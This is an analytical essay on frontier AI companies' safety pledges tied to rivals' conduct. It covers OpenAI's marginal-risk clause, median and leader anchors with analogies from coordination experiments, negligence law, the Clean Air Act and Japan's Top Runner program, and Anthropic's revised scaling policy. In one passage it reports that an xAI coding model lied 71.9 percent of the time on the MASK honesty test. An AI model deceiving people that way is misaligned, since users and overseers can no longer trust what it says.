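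Almost everything therefore depends on the promise that the adjustment will not "meaningfully increase" overall risk. Taken seriously, that promise rules out an increase of 3.7 points, but it would probably permit an adjustment when nearly all attackers could switch, which is when the argument for relaxing is good. But OpenAI hasn't defined a meaningful increase, and it makes the judgment itself when it has a commercial reason to find the increase small.

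OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly may matter more than it seems, because the company would have to tell customers and governments that it was weakening its safeguards, and people would naturally ask which company had provoked it. The change might also have legal consequences. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company which recognizes a risk, guards against it and later weakens the safeguard will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They compare this with the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in several asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could argue that the other mines would have caused the disease anyway, but some courts would hold all the operators liable.

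### Critics and defenders

The clause attracted criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" and accused the companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable AI despite admitting the risks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signaling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure really governed its decisions.

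Neither of them went through the four conditions, at least in the remarks that Goldman and Kahn published. The conditions do make the clause better than a simple right to copy the worst company. But Tegmark was concerned about AI that humans can't control, and that is where a rival's carelessness least excuses a firm's own.

*Marginal risk is BS* uses an analogy to argue against the whole idea of marginal risk. A poorly secured laboratory experiments on dangerous viruses and has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11.4 percent over a year. If a second laboratory is equally careless, the first still adds about 10.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. The analogy works well for accidents and loss of control, but not for an attacker choosing between two suppliers.

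A commenter on the post objects that nobody justifies building advanced AI this way, and that developers build it because they think their contribution makes a good future more likely. That may be why people founded these companies, but the criticism of the clause still holds, because OpenAI did use marginal risk to justify weaker safeguards.

OpenAI argues that a careless rival could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI says it added the promise to stay more protective than that rival to avoid a race to the bottom. The argument about baseline risk is sound for some kinds of misuse, but the framework applies it to every tracked category.

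The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offers a broader defense in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. It argues that a permanently fixed standard could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and that developers might not be able to sustain such a standard without common rules. It adds that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. But it also concedes that irresponsible companies could shift the baseline for everyone, and it calls the choice of baseline an open question.

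OpenAI has more recently argued for shared rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company say that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. They propose that all laboratories accept the same limits, which is a much better response to the problem than letting each relax its limits when another does.

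### Has anyone used such a clause?

No developer has publicly said that it lowered its safeguards under a clause of this kind. OpenAI didn't cite its clause even for Astra. OpenAI promises to acknowledge any adjustment, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't made one. Rivals' conduct may still have influenced its ordinary safeguard reviews.

The closest case is Anthropic, which replaced its safety policy in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The previous policy contained a clause about careless rivals, but Anthropic rewrote the policy rather than use that clause.

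A company may set aside its pledge even without a careless rival. In 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

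## Is the industry median a steadier anchor?

None of the pledges by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta described so far follows the industry median. The closest is Anthropic's promise to match its careful rivals, but that probably means matching the best of them. The evidence on median anchors therefore comes from laboratory games and two older institutions that judge firms by what their peers usually do.

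### What groups do when the median counts

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, ran the classic experiments. Groups of nine people each chose a number from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds. They couldn't talk, and after each round they learned the group's median. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, gives the payoff in dollars for the main version:

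**payoff = 0.6 + 0.1 × median − 0.05 × (median − own choice)²**

Each player earns $1.00 a round if all nine choose 4, and $1.30 if all nine choose 7. But a player who moves from 4 to 7 alone earns only $0.55, and the median stays at 4 until five of the nine have moved to 7.

Every group settled at the median of its first round. In the main version, all six groups settled below 7, although everyone would have earned more at 7. In similar games where payoffs depended on the group's lowest choice, groups of 14 to 16 moved toward the bottom level.

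Part of that contrast may come from the payoffs. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, note that the median games punished large misses much more heavily than the lowest-choice games did. This seems to have affected where groups started. Crawford reports that only 15 percent of players opened with 7 in the main version, compared with 52 percent in a version where every miss paid the same, regardless of size. An AI company that overshoots spends money on care its rivals don't match. Groups in the median games stayed where they started, which matters here because companies are likely to start low if overshooting is very expensive.

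Later experiments are more encouraging. In *Coordination and Transfer*, Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had groups of eight play 42 rounds in which each player tried to match a certain rank among the other seven players' choices, such as the lowest or the second lowest. The payoffs were the same, rescaled, for every rank, and three groups played each version. Choices rose to 7 when the fourth-lowest choice counted, which is the median of a player's rivals, and also when the fifth or sixth lowest counted. Choices were lower when a lower rank counted, so the rank matters even when the payoffs are the same.

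These groups played four times as many rounds as the 1991 groups, and they saw all eight choices after each round instead of only the median. Either difference could explain why their choices rose. Smaller steps between levels may also help, because a player can test a slightly higher level without losing much. In *Evidence on learning in coordination games*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2007) held the payoffs constant and changed only the group size and the rank that counted. Devetag and Ortmann describe an earlier version of this study, in which players in groups of five or seven chose among 101 levels for twice the usual number of rounds, and choices tended to creep upward.

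Communicating before play also helps. In Blume and Ortmann (2007), *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, groups of nine played the median game for eight rounds. Without messages, a majority ended up choosing 7 in only two of eight groups. When players could first make non-binding announcements of their intentions, a majority ended up choosing 7 in seven of eight groups. Making players bid for entry worked better still. Crawford describes an experiment in which 18 people bid each round for nine places in the game. All eight groups reached 7 within three to five rounds, probably because players inferred that anyone who had paid so much meant to aim high.

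AI companies already publish their intentions, which might help them raise the industry median, but they have a reason to mislead one another that players in the median game lacked. A player who plans to choose 4 doesn't want the others to choose 7, because that would cost the player money. A careless AI company, however, may welcome its rivals becoming more careful.

The games also give players no reason to undercut the median. A player who chose a number below it always earned less than one who matched it, whereas an AI company that takes less care than its rivals may ship sooner and win their customers. The experiments are therefore useful evidence about firms that want to match the median or face a penalty for missing it, but poor evidence that the median would be stable among firms that would rather fall short.

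Changing a rule often may also do harm. When Cooper and Van Huyck changed the rank that counted from round to round, the average choice fell from 4.22 to 4.12 over 42 rounds. When they kept it fixed, the average rose from 4.27 to 5.16. Players carried habits from one version of the game into the next, even when they didn't fit. Developers who rewrite their frameworks every month or two could lose some of the benefit of a shared rule in the same way.

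### When a whole trade is behind

Courts have long considered whether a firm can defend itself by showing that it did what everyone else did. The best-known American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which concerned two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. Each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day, but neither tug had a working receiver. Tug companies customarily relied on crews to bring their own radios.

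In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held that two tugs were unseaworthy because they lacked working radios. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." Similarly, in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a court in Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma, even though the profession didn't routinely test patients under 40.

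If the tugs' owner had promised to equip its boats as well as the typical tug company did, it would probably have kept its promise and still lost the barges. A pledge to match the industry median has the same weakness, since it can't require a safeguard that most firms lack. This matters especially in AI, where many safeguards are new and the typical company may not have adopted them yet.

Hand could fault the trade's practice because he had a better one to compare it with. Four other tows were on the same coast that day, and their captains heard the morning forecast, or something like it, and took shelter. Both tug captains also testified that they would have done the same if they had received the evening forecast. So the court had evidence that the device was available, that people used it, and that it would have changed the outcome. A company that signs a median pledge could also check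 the same three things for any safeguard that only a minority of its rivals have.

### Paying firms to beat their peers

Economists have used typical practice in a more demanding way. A regulated monopoly has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator lets it charge enough to cover them. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing the price on the costs of other, identical firms. In Shleifer's model, each firm then cuts its costs to the level best for society.

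Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, similarly pays hospitals rates based on average costs. Suppose the rate for an operation is $10,000. A hospital that performs it for $9,000 keeps the $1,000 difference, and one that spends $11,000 loses $1,000. When many hospitals cut their costs, the average falls, and the rate can fall with it. Regulators have applied the same idea to British water companies, Dutch power grids and Norwegian buses, with mixed results.

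In Shleifer's scheme, the target keeps improving because every firm profits from beating it. But under a median safety pledge, a firm that exceeds the median pays for the extra care and gets nothing for it. To copy the scheme, somebody would have to pay firms for care above the average and charge them for care below it.

For example, a regulator could pay each firm $10 million for every point by which its care exceeded the average of its rivals, and charge the same for every point below. Of the five firms used earlier, at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the firm at 10 has rivals averaging 5, so it would receive $50 million. The firm at 2 has rivals averaging 7, so it would pay $50 million. The firm at 8 would receive $25 million, the firm at 4 would pay $25 million, and the firm at 6 would break even. The regulator would pay out as much as it collected.

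Each firm would then gain from any extra point of care that cost it less than $10 million, whatever its rivals did. If all five added a point, nobody's payment would change, but the industry would be more careful. But the five could also agree to add no extra care, which would save them all money and leave their payments the same. They might also neglect any safeguard that the score didn't measure, much as a hospital might save money by sending patients home too early.

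### Too few firms for a steady middle

Medicare can average over thousands of hospitals, so no single hospital changes the average much. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so the median can move a long way when one enters or disappears.

| What happens | Levels of care afterwards | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 |
| A newcomer with no safeguards arrives | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 5 |
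| Two such newcomers arrive | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 4 |
| The firms at 10 and 8 merge and keep the lower level | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5 |
| The firms at 4 and 2 merge and keep the higher level | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 7 |

In an industry with an odd number of firms, one careless newcomer lowers the median by half the gap between the middle firm and the next one down. In this example the gap is 2, so the median falls by 1. If 41 firms were spread evenly between 2 and 10, the gap would be 0.2 and the median would fall by 0.1. A drafter could list the firms that count toward the median and update the list every few years, but the median would then exclude a new company that had just taken the lead.

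The small number of firms matters less if they make their decisions independently. Suppose each of five equally careful firms has a 20 percent chance of relaxing its safeguards in a given year. If they decide independently, there is about a 6 percent chance that at least three relax, which would lower the median, and about a 67 percent chance that at least one does, which would lower an anchor set by the least careful rival. But if the same pressure moves all five at once, both chances are 20 percent, and the median offers no extra protection.

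AI companies probably fall between these extremes. They compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and they read each other's frameworks. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each loosened their published commitments. They may have had separate reasons, but three changes in the same direction would be enough to move the median of five firms.

### Which firm is in the middle?

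Even if published safety ratings scored every company reliably on each safeguard, a drafter would still have to decide what to take the median of. Suppose three firms score as follows on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Security | Testing | Monitoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Firm B | 4 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Firm C | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Firm B is the median firm on security, Firm C on testing and Firm A on monitoring. A firm that matched the median on every safeguard would score 4 on each. It would be less careful overall than any of the three, because the median excludes the unusually high score each firm gets on its strongest safeguard.

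If all three firms did only what the median required, their averages would fall from 5 to 4, and each would give up its best safeguard. If they treated the median as a minimum, each would raise its weakest score from 2 to 4 and keep its other scores, and their averages would rise to about 5.7. So a pledge that applies to each safeguard separately should be worded explicitly as a minimum.

The result also depends on how firms differ. Suppose instead that each firm scores 8 on one safeguard, 6 on another and 1 on the third, and that each safeguard has one firm at 8, one at 6 and one at 1. Each firm still averages 5, but the median on every safeguard is now 6, so the pledge would require more overall than any firm currently provides.

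A drafter could avoid this by combining the scores first and then taking the median of the totals, but somebody would have to decide how much each safeguard counts. In the table above, Firm B has the middle total if security counts double, Firm C if testing does, and Firm A if monitoring does. Each firm can therefore make itself the industry's median by choosing suitable weights, so the commitment hardly constrains a firm that sets its own weights after seeing its rivals' scores.

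### Who would sign?

A median pledge is a moderate burden for careful firms, because at least half the industry already takes as much care as it requires. Firms below the median would have to improve at once, so they have the most reason not to sign.

If the median is taken only over the firms that sign the pledge, refusals can leave it with almost no signatories. Suppose every firm that would have to raise its standard refuses. Without the firms at 4 and 2, the signatories are at 10, 8 and 6, and their median rises to 8. The firm at 6 would now have to raise its standard, so it leaves. The median of the remaining two is 9, so the firm at 8 leaves as well, and only the most careful firm remains.

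Counting every developer, whether or not it signs, prevents this. The median stays at 6, and the three careful firms can keep their promises without doing anything new. But the two careless firms, which the pledge most needed to change, remain where they were. Negligence law and yardstick regulation avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on volunteers. For example, the court held the owner of the *Hooper* responsible for not carrying radios, even though it had never pledged to carry them.

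## Does a pledge to match the most careful firm raise standards?

When firms match the most careful one, a single firm can raise the standard for all of them. Dario Amodei thinks something like this happens even without a pledge. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and restated the case for it in November 2026.

### How good practice is supposed to spread

According to Amodei, a careful company can publish safety techniques for its rivals to adopt and detailed risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry. Its practices also attract recruits, and Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Customers and journalists sometimes put similar pressure on rivals.

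Amodei compares these pressures to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they work without anyone coordinating them. Any careful company can exert them, but a leading one can raise its rivals' standards more. Amodei concludes that Anthropic can make AI less risky overall than it would be without Anthropic.

Published safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first framework that September. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, many modeled on Anthropic's. According to GovAI, the frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

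The frameworks spread slowly, though. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. It also came nine months after companies promised governments at Seoul to write one. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of which announced theirs that year. Government pressure may therefore explain much of the spread, although governments could ask for such a document more easily once Anthropic had shown that a company could write one.

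The format of safety frameworks also spread more widely than their strictness. Many frameworks describe similar tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they differ in where they set danger thresholds, how often they require tests and what the company must do about a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and what they actually did.

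The November 2025 update cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. One possible reason is that outsiders can see a watermark more easily than they can judge a company's security. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* argues that customers get upset when a model is unreliable and so push its developer to fix it quickly. They have less reason to complain about a danger that falls mostly on other people.

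Companies can also copy one another in dropping a restriction. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all gradually dropped their bans between 2024 and 2026. People disagree about whether military work is unsafe, but Anthropic's example clearly didn't preserve the ban. Customers sometimes reward a company for holding firm. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon, but a few days of downloads are weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

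In the same index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although they faced similar competitive pressure. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all received failing grades. Good examples seem to influence some companies a lot and others hardly at all. A formal pledge to match the leader would require companies to copy it, but only if they signed the pledge.

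### The price of leading

Amodei concedes that a careful company also accelerates the field by being ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees this as a serious problem, because Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and its rivals respond by racing on both superintelligence and safety. Mowshowitz thinks the gain in safety doesn't justify the acceleration, since Anthropic's idea of the "top" is still "woefully inadequate".

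To lower the overall risk, a careful company that joins the race must reduce its rivals' combined risk by more than it adds. Suppose, hypothetically, that three rivals each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 14.3 percent. If a fourth company joins with a risk of 1 percent and its example brings each rival down to 4 percent, the combined risk falls to 12.4 percent. But if its entry also speeds up the race, undoing most of that improvement and leaving each rival at 4.8 percent, the combined risk rises to 14.6 percent, even though each rival is slightly safer than before.

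In this example, the fourth company reduces the total risk only if it brings each rival's risk below about 4.7 percent, including any risk added by the faster race. Nobody has measured either effect for Anthropic, so Amodei's claim about overall risk is much less certain than the claim that some good practices spread.

Mowshowitz also doubts that recruits are reliable messengers. A candidate may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and the company that lost the candidate may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

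The objection about speed applies to leading in capability, but a company can promise to match the most careful firm without leading in capability. As Mowshowitz notes, Amodei accepts that a company can race to the top from second place.

### American factories and the cleanest 12 percent

The US Clean Air Act forces factories to catch up with the cleanest ones. To set limits on hazardous air pollutants, the Environmental Protection Agency collects emissions data through questionnaires and other sources, then ranks the factories in each category. It averages the results of the best 12 percent, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 factories (EPA 2015). Existing factories must do at least as well as that average, and new ones must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar factory.

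Suppose a category has 50 factories. The best 12 percent, six factories, emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 units of a pollutant. Their average is 4, so every existing factory may emit at most 4, and three of the best six have to cut their emissions. A new factory may emit at most 2.

The agency can't relax these minimum limits on grounds of cost, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, confirmed in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001). The agency then considers whether factories could meet stricter limits, and it weighs cost at that second step. Ignoring cost only for the minimum is easier to defend than ignoring it altogether, because some factories have already met the minimum.

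Much of the argument has been about who counts as best. *Sierra Club v. EPA* recounts how the agency set emission limits for hazardous waste incinerators and similar plants. It identified the best 12 percent and based the limits on the pollution controls used by the middle plant in that group. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the limits and won. Two plants with the same equipment can have very different emissions, so a limit based on equipment may be looser than one based on measured emissions. Similarly, two AI companies could both say they filter dangerous requests while one company's filter misses ten times as many as the other's.

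Allowances for normal variation caused another dispute. NACAA, an association of air pollution regulators, examined proposed limits for industrial boilers (NACAA 2012). It found that the agency had calculated the average performance of the best boilers to within a few percent, but had generally overstated how much their emissions varied. As a result, in most subcategories the limit for new boilers, which was supposed to reflect the single best boiler, was looser than the limit for existing ones. In the earlier example, this would happen if the agency added 4 units to the limit for new factories and only 1 to the limit for existing ones, making the limits 6 and 5.

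The 12 percent rule doesn't suit AI well because there are so few frontier developers. In an industry of five firms, the average of the best five is the industry average. If the firms' care levels were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, existing firms would have to match the average of 6, which is also the median, and a newcomer would have to reach 10. A new factory can include good equipment from the start, but a new AI company may have fewer safety staff than its established rivals, so the stricter rule for newcomers could mainly protect those rivals from competition.

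### Japan's most efficient televisions

Japan's Top Runner program, which began in 1998, comes closer to a pure leader anchor. It bases energy-efficiency targets for cars, appliances and other goods on the most efficient product on sale. According to the official guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), a working group measures the products on the market and adjusts the best result for expected technical progress. Manufacturers then have three to ten years to reach the target.

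The targets allow for differences between products, so a large television doesn't have to use as little electricity as a small one. Manufacturers also only have to meet the target on average, weighted by sales. If the target is 100 and a company sells 600 televisions that score 120 and 400 that score 70, its average is 100, so it complies. If a company misses its target, the government can name it publicly or issue recommendations, orders and fines, according to *Japan’s Top Runner Programme*.

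The working group doesn't always count the best product. It excludes custom-made goods, products that a company probably sells at a loss to improve its image, and products whose safety and reliability are still unproven. It can also exclude an unusual technology if a target based on it would drive ordinary products off the market. The guide also warns against giving too much weight to expensive models, since consumers might then have to pay more than the energy savings justify. Even so, APEC's *Household Applicances in Japan and the Philippines* cautions that the most efficient product may not show what is technically and economically feasible for everyone.

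The measured improvements were large. ECCJ (2006), Japan's energy conservation center, published these early results:

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Freezers | 1998–2004 | 22.9% | 29.6% |
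| Petrol cars | 1995–2004 | 23.0% by 2010 | 22.0% |

bigEE, an energy efficiency website, gives averages for 13 product groups of 35 percent expected and 48 percent achieved. There were exceptions. The official guide claims that every category beat expectations, but its own figures include one that improved by 13.1 percent when the government had expected 30.3.

These results show that companies can usually reach a standard set by the best product if they have several years. They don't show how much of the improvement the program caused, since efficiency might have risen anyway. Companies would also beat the forecasts easily if they had held back better designs until the government set the target.

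### Why a firm might hide its best work

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. If a central planner sees a factory beat its quota, the planner may raise next year's quota, so the factory's manager has a reason not to beat it by much. The effect only requires firms to delay becoming more careful, whereas ratcheting down requires someone to become less careful.

The economist Martin Weitzman analyzed the manager's choice in 1980. In a simple version, suppose the manager earns $10 for each unit above the quota, and next year's quota rises by 30 percent of the surplus. One extra unit earns $10 now, but raises the quota by 0.3 units next year, 0.21 the year after, and so on. If the manager discounts future income at 10 percent a year, those later losses are worth $7.50 today. The general formula is

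**value of an extra unit = bonus × discount rate / (discount rate + ratchet rate)**

Here that is $10 × 0.1 / 0.4 = $2.50. The manager therefore keeps only a quarter of the original incentive to do better.

Competition complicates this, because a firm that can improve cheaply might want a strict standard that costs its rivals more. In *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, Amano and Ohashi (2018) tested which motive was stronger among Japanese television makers, using 854 models sold between April 2008 and March 2012. The government set the Top Runner standard around February 2009 and enforced it from April 2012.

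The efficiency of the best new full high-definition televisions jumped around the time the government set the standard, as one would expect if companies had been holding back more efficient models. Other televisions showed no such jump. Efficient full high-definition sets cost companies similar amounts to make, so no company could expect a strict standard to hurt its rivals much more than itself.

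Amano and Ohashi then simulated how companies would have behaved under different incentives. They found that holding back was common and found no incentive to push the standard up. The simulations depend on assumptions about costs and what companies believed, but they fit the sales data. Amano and Ohashi also describe American carmakers in the 1970s, who insisted they couldn't meet new emissions limits. Two months after the government agreed to extend the deadlines, a major manufacturer announced that it had technology that could meet the limits.

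Michaelis and Ziesemer (2015), in *On dynamic standards for energy efficiency in differentiated duopoly*, modeled a similar rule with two firms and two periods. The efficient firm's product in the first period becomes the minimum standard in the second. One choice of inputs gives these levels of efficiency, in arbitrary units:

| | Efficient firm | Other firm | Average product sold |
|---|---|---|---|
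| No rule, either period | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| With the rule, first period | 5 | 1 | 3.7 |
| With the rule, second period | 9 | 5 | 6.3 |

The efficient firm holds back in the first period to keep the later standard low, which lets its rival do less too. Both improve in the second period. The average over the two periods is 5 with or without the rule, so the rule saves no energy. But it benefits consumers, because the products become more alike and the firms compete harder on price.

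This pattern would be worse for AI safety than for electricity. Efficient televisions in the second period can make up for the electricity wasted in the first, but better safeguards later can't undo a catastrophe that happened while companies were holding them back.

### Should a developer reveal a costly safeguard?

Suppose several AI companies have promised to match their most careful rival, and one of them develops an expensive safeguard. At first the company can drop the safeguard without breaking its promise, because the pledge only requires it to match its rivals. Once they copy the safeguard, the company has to keep it to match them. By revealing the safeguard, the company may therefore commit itself to paying for it indefinitely.

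Suppose that announcing the safeguard would earn the company $10 million more this year than it costs, because cautious customers would like it. Next year its models will be larger and its rivals will have the same protection, so keeping the safeguard will cost $30 million more than it brings in. The company would lose $20 million over the two years, so it does better by not announcing. But if the rivals' extra costs would let it win $25 million of business from them, announcing the safeguard would gain it $5 million overall.

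Frontier developers hire similar staff and buy similar computing equipment, so their costs may be fairly close. In that respect they resemble the makers of full high-definition televisions, who held back. But a company can't attract recruits with a safeguard that nobody knows about. If Amodei is right about how much recruits care, the gain from revealing a safeguard could outweigh the fear of a higher standard.

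Companies can also have a reason to hide how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's earlier safety policy required very costly safeguards, or even a pause, if a model reached a higher danger threshold. GovAI reports that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached that threshold, and that the company cited the problem as one reason for changing the policy.

A company may instead manipulate the category its product falls into. *Unintended Consequences of Japan's Eco-Car Policies* (Okajima, Okajima and colleagues, 2026) examines how carmakers strategically adjusted their cars' weight under a tax incentive. An AI company could similarly claim that its model is too specialized for a rival's safeguard to be relevant, much as xAI did when it exempted its coding model from its own honesty rule.

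### What the remedies give away

A cost limit makes firms less afraid to sign the pledge. Anthropic's "general upleveling" clause has one, and GovAI calls the clause a valuable addition that other companies should copy. But the limit excuses the firms that find a safeguard most expensive, and if they assess their own costs, they have a reason to exaggerate them. A leader that hopes to burden its rivals also has less reason to reveal a good safeguard if they can refuse it whenever their costs are higher. The Clean Air Act avoids these problems by ignoring cost when it sets the minimum, but this could force some factories to spend a great deal or close.

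More time to comply makes the duty cheaper and reduces the incentive to hide. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a $30 million loss five years away counts as about $19 million today. But people go without the better protection while they wait, and the target may be out of date when it takes effect. The average television introduced in 2011 already beat the 2012 target by 40 percent on Amano and Ohashi's measure. AI changes so quickly that a three-year deadline would probably cover several generations of models. A few months might be enough to copy a filter, but not to rebuild a data center's security.

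Firms could instead match the average of a top group. If the three most careful firms are at 10, 8 and 6, their average is 8. If the leader improves from 10 to 13, the average rises by one point, whereas a standard set by the leader alone would rise by three. In the quota example, if the ratchet rate fell by the same proportion, from 30 to 10 percent, an extra unit would be worth $5 to the manager instead of $2.50. One firm's exaggerated claim or expensive mistake would also do less damage. But the group standard starts two points below the leader's, and it barely changes when only one firm has a valuable safeguard.

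If the leader explains how its safeguard works, rivals can copy it more easily and have less excuse to refuse. But the leader gives up some of its advantage, and a detailed description may help attackers get around the safeguard.

An agreement to share safeguards can also slow their development, because a company gains less from inventing one if its rivals will automatically receive it. Amano and Ohashi recount that the US Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to restrain competition in pollution-control equipment, partly through joint research and an agreement to share patents. The case ended in a settlement. An AI company that voluntarily publishes a method is less likely to cause this problem, because its rivals can still gain by inventing something better.

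## What does a floor that ignores rivals add?

An absolute floor matters most when rivals are least careful, because pledges that follow rivals then require very little. That is also when a company must sacrifice the most to keep the floor. Anthropic's framework is the best test so far of whether a company will keep a high floor, and Anthropic gave up most of it before facing those sacrifices.

### Why Anthropic lowered its floor

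Anthropic's 2023 framework introduced AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models that pose a given degree of danger. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have the next level's safeguards ready in time. It defined the third level in detail but left the fourth and above largely undefined, expecting to complete them once it knew more about the models.

Anthropic reached the third level, which mainly concerns people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. It built classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and in May 2025 it activated the full set of safeguards. It considers the cost reasonable.

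The fourth level looked much harder. Anthropic feared that it couldn't build some of the safeguards alone, and it had found its own thresholds difficult to apply. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Governments had also turned toward competitiveness and growth, so Anthropic couldn't expect a law to hold its rivals to the same standard.

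The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Anthropic still has a floor, but it is lower than before. According to GovAI, Anthropic commits to at least the third level's protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. It dropped its promise to pause and turned stronger standards, such as protection against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry, but it didn't weaken any safeguard already in use. GovAI describes this as replacing a high starting point that could be lowered with a low one that can be raised.

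Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals above the floor. It calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and will publicly grade its own progress toward them.

### The case for promising less

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at greater length than the company did. Karnofsky thinks that a public goal motivates a company most when it is ambitious but within reach. To block misuse of Claude, Anthropic needed help from many busy departments, and the third safety level gave them a common reason to cooperate. The fourth level implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from governments' hackers, possibly within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that without a long pause or something close to it. Staff could therefore only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and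 hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone else to stop. A company may lose the ability to show that its model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused during that interval, it would look alarmist and some competitors would see an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

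This argument also counts against reciprocal pledges. If some rivals would never reciprocate, offering to match them achieves little, and Karnofsky expects Anthropic's promises about competitors to do little good or harm. That leaves regulation as the main remedy. GovAI argued in March 2026 that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should be pushing more actively for stronger rules. In November, Amodei asked Congress for rules that would slow the whole industry, which partly answers that criticism.

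GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the promise's exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They still think that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk won't provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies would imitate Anthropic by dropping their promises to delay dangerous models, but without publishing anything like its Roadmap and Risk Reports.

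They also suggest some floors that Anthropic could have met. It could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the goals in its Roadmap, or promised to get the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability. Neither promise would become much harder to keep if a rival turned careless, so a company under pressure would have less reason to break it.

### Promises that other people relied on

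In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the old policy later, but thinks Anthropic still broke promises that people had relied on. Even if the change was right, Mowshowitz thinks the company should face consequences for breaking them.

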